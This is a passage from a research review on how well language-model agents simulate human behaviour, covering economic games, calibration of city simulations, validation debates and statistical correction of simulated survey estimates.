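The agents also followed different rules from people. The researchers measured how likely players were to cooperate, given their own last move and the share of neighbours who had cooperated. On the grid, after an agent had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After an agent had defected, its neighbours' cooperation affected it in the opposite way from how it affected people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the 39-point error to 25 points but did not correct the reversed response. A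 simulation like this might reproduce the original experiment but wrongly predict the effects of a policy that changes who people's neighbours are.

### Following a norm or remembering a result

Memorisation is a particular risk with famous games. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that its agents offered an average of 41 points out of 100 in the ultimatum game and often rejected low offers, which it presents as evidence of human-like behaviour. A model that had memorised published human results could produce the same average.

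Researchers can help separate these explanations by changing the wording of the rules or the payoffs. An agent with stable preferences should behave much as before if only the wording changes, but if the payoffs change, its behaviour should change in a way that its preferences can explain.

Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, without changing the wording, lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. Most such changes had little effect, however. When SILICA presented the same information in a different form, only 8 of 71 comparisons shifted significantly. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to keep models from relying on what they had memorized about the game by calling the two actions "green" and "brown", but the models could still recognize it from the payoffs.

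To test how models respond to changed payoffs, Bin Tareaf gave responders in the ultimatum game 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder maximizing its points would then reject anything below 40, whereas one following a remembered human threshold would reject only offers below about 30. Only offers between these two values can distinguish the two behaviors, and most models never made such offers, so Bin Tareaf showed every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

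Only a version of DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the study, set the right threshold for the payoffs, refusing nearly all offers up to 37 and accepting those of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold only part of the way, from 25 to 33, and Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10 when it should have raised it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing.

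Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the new one it refused 30 points and accepted 33. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a remembered boundary. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, guilt could also explain the result under the Fehr–Schmidt formula. For an agent with no envy and a guilt weight of 0.2, the 40-point payment for rejecting is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32. The agent would therefore refuse 30 and accept 33, and in the ordinary game it would accept everything. A researcher could test the two explanations by varying the payment for rejection, since the threshold should keep moving if guilt is the cause.

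An agent's memory of how a whole game usually goes can also affect its last move. When Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Human players often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, but in this version an agent had nothing to gain by defecting.

Such results are easy to misread. In the naming game, showing every agent the same ten names in the same order made it look as if six models weren't negotiating at all. They agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which SILICA could detect agreement. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of these models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same name in each run, so they also seem to share a preference for certain names.

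### Norms in other societies

The human results in SILICA come mostly from students in Europe, North America and Israel, and sharing norms differ considerably between societies. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. A program searched the web for each society's characteristics, and a language model turned the results into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played the dictator and ultimatum games as a typical member of each society, 100 times for each task.

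The agents' behaviour differed between societies, broadly as anthropologists would expect. Agents representing the Machiguenga and Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within the family, were more selfish than those representing the Aché, who share their catch widely. But the agents rejected offers in the ultimatum game more often than the real people did. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that this may be a flaw, or that the profiles may reflect societies that have become more involved in markets since the experiments. New human data would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

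The agreement is also only qualitative, and it may not require much understanding of the societies. A profile that describes sharing within the family already suggests how the agent should play. Researchers had published ultimatum results for five of the six societies long before GPT-3.5, so the model or the web search could have supplied them. The exception is the Yanomami, whose agent made fairly selfish offers but often rejected low ones. Fieldwork could test this prediction.

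The profiles also came mostly from Western sources, such as Wikipedia and National Geographic. González Bonorino and colleagues propose using songs and stories from the societies themselves. Even then, one profile per society can't show how much its members differ.

### Personality-tuned players

Personality is an obvious source of differences between players within a society, but a short personality description in the prompt can change an agent's behavior too much. In SILICA, two models that cooperated in every round without a persona never cooperated when given a self-interested one.

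Fine-tuning on text by people with different personalities might make agents vary more realistically, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Krabbe and Shi trained two small models on forum posts and everyday dialogues labelled with Myers–Briggs personality types. The models then played pairs of characters in situations such as a dispute between neighbours about wearing masks, and three other language models guessed each speaker's type. The trained models were no better at playing their assigned personalities than the original models given only a prompt.

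The judges often disagreed, so the test could have missed an improvement. The training labels were also doubtful, because psychologists question the reliability of Myers–Briggs types and a program had guessed the labels for the dialogues. The study did not include economic games, so we still don't know whether personality-tuned models make better players. A convincing test would check whether personality is related to generosity and trust in the agents as it is in people.

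## Calibrating a whole simulation to observed social data

A simulated society can differ from a real one even when each agent behaves plausibly. To calibrate it, researchers can compare the simulation's overall results, such as hourly traffic or the spread of opinion, with records of a real society, then adjust the agents or their surroundings until the two match. This can greatly improve the match, but a simulation that fits the records for the wrong reasons may still mispredict the effects of a new policy.

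### How small errors grow

The agents in a simulation usually run on the same model and share its biases, and adding more agents doesn't remove those biases. A shared bias can also grow when agents influence one another. Suppose 100 people share a post, and each share leads to one new share in the next round. The table shows what happens if agents pass the post on slightly more or less readily than people do.

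| New shares per share | Start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents: 1.1 | 100 | 161 | 259 | 673 |
| Agents: 0.9 | 100 | 59 | 35 | 12 |

A test of single decisions would show an error of only 10%, but by round 20 the simulated post is either spreading almost seven times as fast as the real one or has nearly died out. Agents do seem more easily swayed in some settings. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes influenced later reactions more strongly among agents than among people. Testing agents one at a time won't necessarily reveal the group's bias, because interaction can magnify individual biases, overturn them or create new ones, according to earlier work cited in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*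 (2026).

A simulation's results also depend on the rules of its environment. Suppose 100 agents stand between two exits and each heads for the one that looks emptier. If they all decide at the same moment, they may all rush to the same exit, but if they decide one after another, they split about evenly. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers often treat such rules as technical details, although the order of actions, the information each agent sees and the options it has can determine the result. For example, a platform might limit the reach of false stories. In a simulation that consists only of conversations, a researcher can mention this policy in the prompt but can't change what the agents see.

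### Drift in simulated discussions

*LLMs are Introvert* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated discussions of three events with the real ones on Reddit. Over seven rounds, the agents' average attitude moved further from neutral than people's did, and their attitudes became less varied. By the end, the average was off by 0.108 and the standard deviation by 0.087. The researchers then redesigned the agents to interpret social cues, set goals and weigh the consequences before replying, with a memory guided by emotion. This cut the error in the average to 0.052, but the error in the standard deviation fell only from 0.087 to 0.082.

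How far opinions converge depends heavily on the model. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, a six-question survey placed every agent on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47 and ended between 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. Small differences in how readily agents give way could produce a gap like this. If each agent moves 5% of the way towards the group's average each round, the standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.17 over 20 rounds, but if each moves 2%, it falls only to 0.31.

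Some agents changed their opinions even without discussion, when the researchers surveyed them for 20 rounds but didn't let them write or read any statements. The table shows the final standard deviation for four models.

| Model | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

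Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion as with it, so their convergence during discussion does not show that they persuaded one another. However, when the personas were strongly committed to one side, all the agents kept to their side without discussion, while only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did so with it.

The study shows that the choice of model can determine whether a simulated society reaches agreement, and that a finding from one model may not hold for another. It had no human discussion groups, so it can't show which model is most realistic.

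Researchers can make simulated agents disagree more by prompting them to. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which networks of agents tended towards accurate consensus and split into camps only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing views. Such a simulation may look more realistic, but the researcher has added much of the division it was supposed to explain.

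A simulation that covers days or weeks also needs people who change realistically over time. In their benchmark of simulated employees, Vaid and Whillans also tested how strongly each day's circumstances affected ratings such as engagement and trust. About 73% of these relationships were in the right direction, but the correlations were only around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in studies of real people. Changing the prompt didn't help. A single model wrote all the accounts of the employees' days, so the weak correlations may be due as much to the accounts as to the ratings. Either way, a simulation in which a bad day hardly affects anyone is a poor guide to how a heavier workload would affect people over a month.

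### Choosing what to fit and what to change

Calibration starts with choosing which totals to match. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, simulated about 12,300 people leaving a university graduation ceremony in a football stadium. They used videos of the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies to measure how many people were in one area over time, where they were, and which way they walked. Matching only the number of people would not be enough, because a simulation could do that with everyone walking in the wrong direction.

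The next step is to run the simulation with many settings and compare each run with the data. Zhao and colleagues varied settings such as walking speed and how long people waited before leaving. They allowed only realistic values, so that the simulation couldn't match the videos by making people walk impossibly fast. On each measure, they scored a setting by its error in the worse of the two years, which penalised settings that fitted only one ceremony.

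A setting that gets the timing right may get the directions wrong. The researchers therefore discarded a setting only if another did at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best trade-offs a simulation can achieve.

The frontier also helps a researcher decide whether to keep adjusting the settings or change the design. More tuning is unlikely to help if the best settings are already at the edge of what is realistic, or if changing the settings hardly affects the error. Sometimes the agents lack a behavior they need to match the real data. For example, if simulated guests can't stop to take photographs, adjusting their walking speed won't make the crowd linger as a real one does.

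Zhao and colleagues added a language model to a conventional crowd simulation to help decide when and where people went. Walking directions improved, but timing and positions got worse, so the design would have looked like a success if they had measured only direction. A second design improved the timing and repaired the positions while keeping much of the gain in direction.

Finally, the researcher tests the chosen settings with several new runs on a period or place not used in the fitting, because the best of many settings fits well partly by chance. Both ceremonies helped select the settings here, so a proper test would need a third ceremony or another stadium. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) divides its data by time instead. Its simulated users are too active, so the paper fits a correction to their output from before an online experiment and applies it to their output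 during the experiment. This works only if the error stays the same when the experiment changes what users see.

### CityReal, a calibrated Tokyo

The most detailed example of calibrating language-model agents to a whole population is *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026), from Toyota's subsidiary Woven by Toyota. *CityReal* simulated 3,000 residents of the Tokyo area with GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent has a persona, a memory and a budget. Separately prompted modules handle decisions such as planning the day and choosing a destination and means of transport.

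Calibration leaves the model's weights alone and adds a short text, called an adapter, to the prompts. An adapter might make a retired resident a little more inclined to walk. All the adapters start empty, and the system develops them in five steps:

1. It simulates 500 residents who cover the main types of people and compares them with real totals, such as distances travelled and means of transport.
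2. A language model examines the gaps and proposes several changes. Each names a module, a group of residents and a direction, such as more walking among students.
3. Another language model rewrites the adapter for each member of the group to suit that person. It can describe only tendencies, so the system rejects any text with clock times, exact distances or words such as "always".
4. The system runs the simulation again to score each proposal, then chooses where to continue. It does this for up to 20 rounds.
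5. Each of the other 2,500 residents receives the adapters of the most similar resident among the 500.

The fourth step uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The starting point is the root of a tree, and each proposed change is a branch that further changes can extend. The search spends most of its time on promising branches but sometimes returns to less explored ones, so it can find changes that work only in combination. A simpler search that always made the best immediate change improved quickly and then stalled.

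The score R compares each gap d with the gap before calibration, d₀:

R = (geometric mean of d ÷ d₀) × plausibility penalty × variety penalty

Lower scores are better. Bougie and colleagues chose a geometric mean to stop any one measure from dominating, but it can still favor an uneven fit. With two measures, reducing one gap to 1% of its original size and leaving the other unchanged gives a score of √(0.01 × 1) = 0.10, while reducing both gaps to 20% gives a worse score of 0.20. Researchers therefore need to check each measure separately.

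The plausibility penalty applies if agents too often have to abandon what they are doing for an urgent need, such as hunger or exhaustion. The variety penalty applies if agents in the same group become more than 20% less varied than before calibration. Because this penalty compares agents with their uncalibrated versions, not with people, it doesn't penalise a lack of variety that was there from the start.

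Calibration brought the simulation's totals much closer to Japanese survey data. Bougie and colleagues measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It fell from 0.066 to 0.0016 for how people spend their time and from 0.058 to 0.0021 for how they travel. Using all 3,000 residents in the search would have lowered these figures only to 0.0010 and 0.0012. With just 100 residents, the figures were 0.0072 and 0.0103, because such a small group left out some less common types of people. The calibration cost about $248.

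These results show that the search can fit its target totals, since means of transport is one of the fitted measures and the paper also treats time use as a calibrated target. A separate test of well-being gives better evidence of how well the simulation predicts. After three simulated weeks, agents matched to real survey participants answered a questionnaire that placed them in one of five well-being categories. CityReal scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for an earlier system and 0.45 for a conventional machine-learning model trained on people's real activities and locations.

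The researchers also made it rain in the simulation. Agents moved indoors and walked less, but kept going to work. These changes are plausible, but the researchers did not compare them with people's behavior on a real rainy day. They warn that the adapters may need recalibrating for another city.

### A heatwave in Philadelphia

Researchers can also put observed behaviour directly into the agents' prompts. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, simulated 369 residents of Philadelphia on a normal summer weekday and during a heatwave in July 2024. They started with AgentSociety, a platform whose agents act on needs such as hunger, energy, safety and company. Agents representing employed adults spent much of the day on biological needs such as eating and sleeping, and did almost no work. Each decision, such as resting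 when tired, could make sense by itself, but together the decisions did not produce a normal working day.

In the improved, "grounded" version, each agent also received a typical day based on time diaries from people with similar work, health and family circumstances. Its prompt included the likelihood of each activity at the current time of day and an instruction to follow the routine unless it had a reason to change.

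| | Ungrounded agents | Grounded agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's activities on a normal day | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with people's activities in the heatwave | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Size of the change between the two, as a share of the human change | 21% | 46% |

The result for the normal day mainly shows that agents can follow a routine they have been given. The heatwave is a stronger test, because Xia and colleagues compared the agents with a survey of 603 people that they had not used to build them. But people keep much of their routine in a heatwave, so an agent that ignored the heat might also score well. Comparing the agents' score with the score of an unchanged normal routine would show how much their reactions to the heat improved the match.

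The change between the two days is therefore more informative, and the grounded agents changed their behaviour less than half as much as people did. Like people, they spent less time on biological needs and more on leisure, but they were less accurate about work and travel. Xia and colleagues suggest that the agents lacked information such as employers' schedules and indoor temperatures. The change measured in people is also uncertain, because it apparently comes from comparing a national time-use survey with an online survey in Philadelphia, so some of it may come from differences between the surveys rather than from the heat.

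### Different models with the same totals

Several wrong models can fit the same totals, a problem known as equifinality. Suppose 60% of a city's commuters take the train each day. In one simulation, every commuter has a 60% chance of taking it each morning. In another, 60% of commuters always take the train and 40% always drive. Both match the total, but they differ in how many commuters a campaign to get people to try the train could target. In the first, only about 1% of commuters go a five-day working week without taking it (0.4⁵), while in the second, 40% never take it.

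When Bougie and colleagues removed the personas from CityReal's agents but kept the calibration, the divergence for time use was 0.0091. This is worse than the full system's 0.0016, but only about a seventh of the divergence for agents with personas and no calibration. Calibrated agents can thus come fairly close to the right totals without personas.

One remedy is pattern-oriented modelling, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes as requiring a simulation to match several patterns at different levels at once. In the train example, a researcher could check what share of commuters travel the same way two days in a row. The first simulation predicts 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) and the second predicts 100%, so records of individual journeys would rule out at least one of them. Pattern-oriented modelling is harder with language models because a researcher can't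 inspect the rule behind an agent's decisions and replace it if it's wrong.

### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg consider validation the central problem of this research. They reviewed 35 studies, found in a March 2025 search, in which language-model agents interacted to simulate human social behaviour. In 22 studies, the evidence was mainly subjective, such as a judgement that the agents seemed believable, and 15 had no other kind of evidence. Sometimes another language model made the judgement. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, but most relied on a single run.

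Some researchers argue that a simulation needs operational validity, meaning that it is accurate enough for its purpose. To study how a feed's algorithm affects behaviour, for example, a researcher has to check what agents share and how they respond to what they see; showing that the posts are well written doesn't help much.

Researchers could trust an older agent-based model either because it matched detailed data or because it was simple enough for readers to see how it worked. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, divides a city using only a few rules about where people prefer to live. Language-model simulations are too complicated and opaque to be understood this way, and Larooij and Törnberg find that they rarely match detailed data. A language model may also produce a familiar pattern, such as an echo chamber, because its training data describes it.

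Checking whether a result is robust can be expensive. In one example, a single run with 100 agents interacting ten times per step for 100 steps cost about $5 with one of the cheapest models in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000, or $100,000 with a model that costs $100 per run. One way to reduce the cost is to search on part of the population, as CityReal did with a sixth of its own.

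Most of the replies accept the diagnosis but disagree about what to do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) proposes limiting the claims, arguing that such simulations are mainly useful for finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses, and that their agents' lack of variety restricts what they can reliably show. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness audits before researchers draw scientific claims from simulations. Others try to improve the evidence. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), for instance, compares simulated users with what real users did instead of asking whether they seem plausible.

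*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) separates prediction from explanation. A barometer can help predict the weather without causing it, and a simulation can be useful for prediction without working as society does, provided researchers can check its predictions against real outcomes. A policy that nobody has tried has no outcomes to check, so researchers need a reason to think the simulation gets its results in the same way as the real society. The paper finds that early studies often offered evidence about individual agents as if it supported claims about the whole society. Feedback on single steps, as in SimPref, is also not enough to support such claims.

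*SocioVerse2* (2026) applies this restriction to its own results. Its system, which has simulated 19,235 agents over 15 steps, can run the same society with and without a policy. The paper describes the difference as a result within the simulation and says that claims about real effects need outside evidence.

Researchers can gather such evidence when a policy is about to change. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a two-stage protocol in which a simulation must first reproduce known experimental findings and then make new predictions. For example, researchers could calibrate agents on a city's travel data from before a fare increase, publish their forecast, and compare it with the journeys people make afterwards. The forecast should be more accurate than a baseline that simply repeats last year's travel.

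## Using simulated results alongside a human sample

Even a simulation that can't replace people may help a researcher who also has some human data. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using simulated participants:

- Researchers can check agents against people on some tasks, then treat them as interchangeable with people on related tasks that have no human data.
- They can simulate many possible studies and run only the most promising ones with people.
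- They can combine simulated answers with a human sample, using the human answers to remove the simulation's bias. This is statistical correction, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration.

Replacing human participants with simulated ones is the most ambitious use and the hardest to justify. If it worked, researchers could study small minorities, give questionnaires too long for anyone to finish, or survey people from the past.

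### Why a good match may not carry over

We expect someone who can explain what a metaphor is to recognise one. Language models often pass one test of a concept but fail another that people would find easy, so success on one task is weaker evidence of success on the next than it would be for a person.

Hullman and colleagues describe two conditions, from Ludwig and colleagues (2025), under which agents could safely replace people. The model's training data must not include the tasks, and the agents' errors must not change the quantity of interest. A low error rate does not guarantee the second condition.

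Suppose 50% of Party A's supporters and 60% of Party B's would donate to a charity. A simulation that predicts 90% of the people in each party correctly can still reverse this difference. If all its errors in Party A are non-donors predicted to donate, and all its errors in Party B are donors predicted to refuse, the simulated donation rates are 60% for Party A and 50% for Party B.

Using artificial data, Egami and colleagues (2024) found that labels with 90% accuracy biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors in a new study, a researcher would need the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

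### How well simulations predict experiments

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 against 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans in each condition, then took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the human results.

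*Nature* published a revised version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects remained high for studies not yet published or posted at the model's training cutoff, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. Correlations were also lower in 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

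The results were weaker for the 156 psychology and management experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated with language models. Simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.5. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Hullman and colleagues report that the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

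The models' false-positive rate, which reached 83%, is just as important. Suppose a researcher uses a model to test 100 new hypotheses, of which 20 are true. If the model detects 81% of real effects and reports an effect for 83% of the false hypotheses, it will produce about 16 true findings and 66 false ones. Only a fifth of its significant results are true, the same proportion as among the original hypotheses, so the simulation has not helped the researcher identify which hypotheses are true.

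That example may be too pessimistic. The 81% and 83% are each the highest figure for any model, and they may come from different models. Some effects that were not significant in people may also be real but too small for the original samples to detect.

### Tests on newer models

False positives remain a problem in newer models. Ye and colleagues compared Chiron, their model trained on human data, with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the model Chiron started from. The other four models got the direction of about 80% of effects right. In 53 significance tests, they found 29 to 31 of the human effects but correctly found no effect only 2 to 5 times. Chiron found only 20 of the human effects but correctly found no effect 14 times.

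The main cause is that agents in the same condition give answers that are too similar, which makes even a small difference between conditions look significant. In one study, each of the three frontier models produced a pair of conditions with no variation within either one. Chiron ranked last on these tests by F1, a popular score, because F1 doesn't count correct findings of no effect.

A recent model can still come close to the human result in a particular experiment. Hoq and Weninger simulated a study in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them with an AI-generated credibility label. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the label explained (partial η²) and how much higher people rated headlines favouring their own side than those favouring the other.

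| | Variation explained by the label | Advantage of own side, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 16.8% | 0 |

The label had a significant effect in all three models, so a count of replicated effects would have included Llama's result as a success, even though it was hugely inflated. GPT-5.2 may have avoided this partly because its agents rated many different headlines, which gave their answers some natural variation.

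### Forecasting an effect without simulating anyone

A researcher who only wants to know the size of an effect may not need simulated participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the effects directly, without web access. Nearly all of the studies were randomised trials, and the studies' results first appeared in 2026, after each model's training cutoff.

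GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Many of the effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often have been close too. But Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

The models also gave useful estimates of uncertainty. Each forecast came with a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

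*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that human forecasters also overestimate treatment effects. Astra's forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. Differences between the reported effects were about 0.86 times as large as the differences between its forecasts.

These trials may have been unusually easy to forecast, because Vivalt chose ones with detailed plans and could match and standardise only some of the results. The main sample has 1,459 of the original 14,103 questions. Vivalt also did not simulate participants in the same trials, so the study can't show which method is more accurate. But the result fits the earlier finding that assistants are often better at estimating a group's answers than at answering as its members.

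### Choosing what to study next

Simulation is less risky when researchers use it only to decide which studies to run with people. Suppose a psychologist suspects that mindfulness exercises make students study more. The psychologist could choose from many exercises and many ways to measure studying, and perhaps only a few combinations would show an effect. A pilot with 20 students per combination would be very noisy. Thousands of simulated students would remove most of the noise, though not the model's bias.

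That bias matters because effects in social science are often small. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Manning and colleagues in which simulations of bargaining, auctions and other social situations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two they failed to predict were among the smaller effects.

Simulations that exaggerate every effect may still rank treatments well. How well they do so depends on the subject, and Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated results alongside the human ones so that others can compare the two. Laboratories would also need to test some low-ranked designs with people, because otherwise nobody would discover the good designs that the simulation had ranked too low.

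Forecasts can also guide the choice. Vivalt suggests concentrating research on questions where the models' forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy. A trial is less informative when its result is easy to predict.

### Correcting a simulated estimate

Statistical correction uses people's answers to measure the simulation's error. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults support a new tax. In a large simulated population, 62% support it. The researcher also surveys a small random sample of real adults and simulates the same people. In this sample, 51% of the real adults support the tax, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation is 9 points too high for these people, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

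In general, if yᵢ is person i's answer, fᵢ is the simulated answer for the same person, and f̃ⱼ is an answer from the large simulated population, then

estimate = (1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

where N is the number of answers in the simulated population and n is the number of people in the human sample. A constant bias cancels out. If every simulated answer were 20 points higher, the first term would rise by 20 and the second would fall by 20.

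This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to classical survey methods that combined a random sample with a statistical model's predictions.

We can also write the estimate as 51 + (62 − 60) = 53. The simulated population is 2 points more supportive than the simulated versions of the people in the sample, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few supporters. The estimate therefore starts from the human result of 51 and uses the simulation only to correct for chance in who was sampled.

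If the simulation predicts individuals poorly, the adjustment will mostly be noise, so researchers give it a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (average in the simulated population − average for the simulated sample)

A weight of 1 gives 53%, as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation and gives 51%.

### What a correlation is worth

The best weight is the one that makes the estimate's variance as small as possible. With unlimited simulated answers, the simulated population's average has no sampling error, and the variance is

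(σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) ÷ n

Here σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them across people. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσ_y ÷ σ_f, and putting this weight into the formula leaves

σ_y²(1 − ρ²) ÷ n

A human sample alone has a variance of σ_y² ÷ n, so the simulation reduces the variance by the square of the correlation.

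| Correlation | Reduction in variance | People needed for the precision of a human-only sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

With the twins in the Columbia mega-study, which had a correlation of about 0.2, a researcher would thus need about 40 fewer people per 1,000. In the tax example, the human and simulated answers have similar spreads, so the best weight is roughly equal to the correlation. The best estimate is about 51.4% if the correlation is 0.2 and 52.4% if it is 0.7. With 500 people, the margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 4.3 at the lower correlation and 3.1 at the higher one.

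Using the full adjustment (a weight of 1) with a poor simulation can be worse than using no simulation. If the correlation is 0.2 and the spreads are equal, the variance is 1.6 times that of the human sample alone.

With a limited number of simulated answers, the reduction in variance is ρ² × N ÷ (n + N). Ten simulated answers per person therefore give 91% of the maximum reduction, and 20 give 95%. The gains also levelled off at about 10 to 20 simulated answers per person in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), which derives these formulas for planning studies.

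The gains in practice have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study with a "mixed-subjects design," in which Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. For an estimate of an average, a correlation of 0.35 between simulated and human decisions would produce a gain of that size. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) added simulated answers to 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

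Simpler predictions than a simulation's can also reduce the number of people a study needs. In one of Chen and colleagues' medical examples, a study of blood pressure needed 187 patients without predictions. A simple model that used only age cut this to 149, and a more complex one that also used sex, race and body measurements cut it to 142. If age, sex and education predict survey answers as well as an agent does, the researcher can get the same reduction in sample size from an ordinary regression.

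Savings also tend to be small for rare outcomes. In another of their examples, melanoma appeared in 1.8% of the skin images. An image model was fairly good at telling these images from the others, but using it reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. A company measuring a rare customer complaint could have the same problem.

### Correcting a treatment effect

In an experiment, a researcher can correct the simulated results for the treatment and control groups separately, then subtract the control estimate from the treatment estimate. The reduction in the number of human participants needed depends on how well the agents predict differences between people within each group.

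The 0.85 from the 70 survey experiments measures how well GPT-4 predicted which treatments would have larger effects. The saving depends instead on predicting which people in the same group will give higher answers, so the 0.85 doesn't imply a saving of 72%. If all the agents in a group gave the same answer, the correlation within that group would be zero and the simulation would save nothing, even if it predicted the treatment effect perfectly.

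When each person takes part in both conditions, the relevant correlation is between the simulated and real changes in each person's answers. Agents might predict these changes well even if they predict the answers themselves only moderately well, or the reverse.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when each of several such estimators improves precision. They also provide software that helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between human participants and simulated answers.

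### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the human sample represents the target population, or that the researcher can weight it so that it does. Suppose agents overstate support for the tax by 9 points among students but are accurate for everyone else. Using a sample of students to correct the estimate for the whole population would wrongly lower it by nearly 9 points, no matter how many simulated people the researcher added.

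The simulated population must also have the same mix of people as the target population. If it contains too many graduates, the gap between 62% and 60% may reflect their views rather than chance in who was sampled. Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible method by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) for samples that do not match the target population. It needs only one correct model, either of how the sample differs from the population or of the answers.

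The researcher must not fit the agents to the same people who provide the correction, because the agents' errors for those people would be unusually small and the correction would be too small for everyone else. The model and prompt must also stay the same throughout. If a company updates its model after the researcher has simulated the human sample, the biases may no longer cancel.

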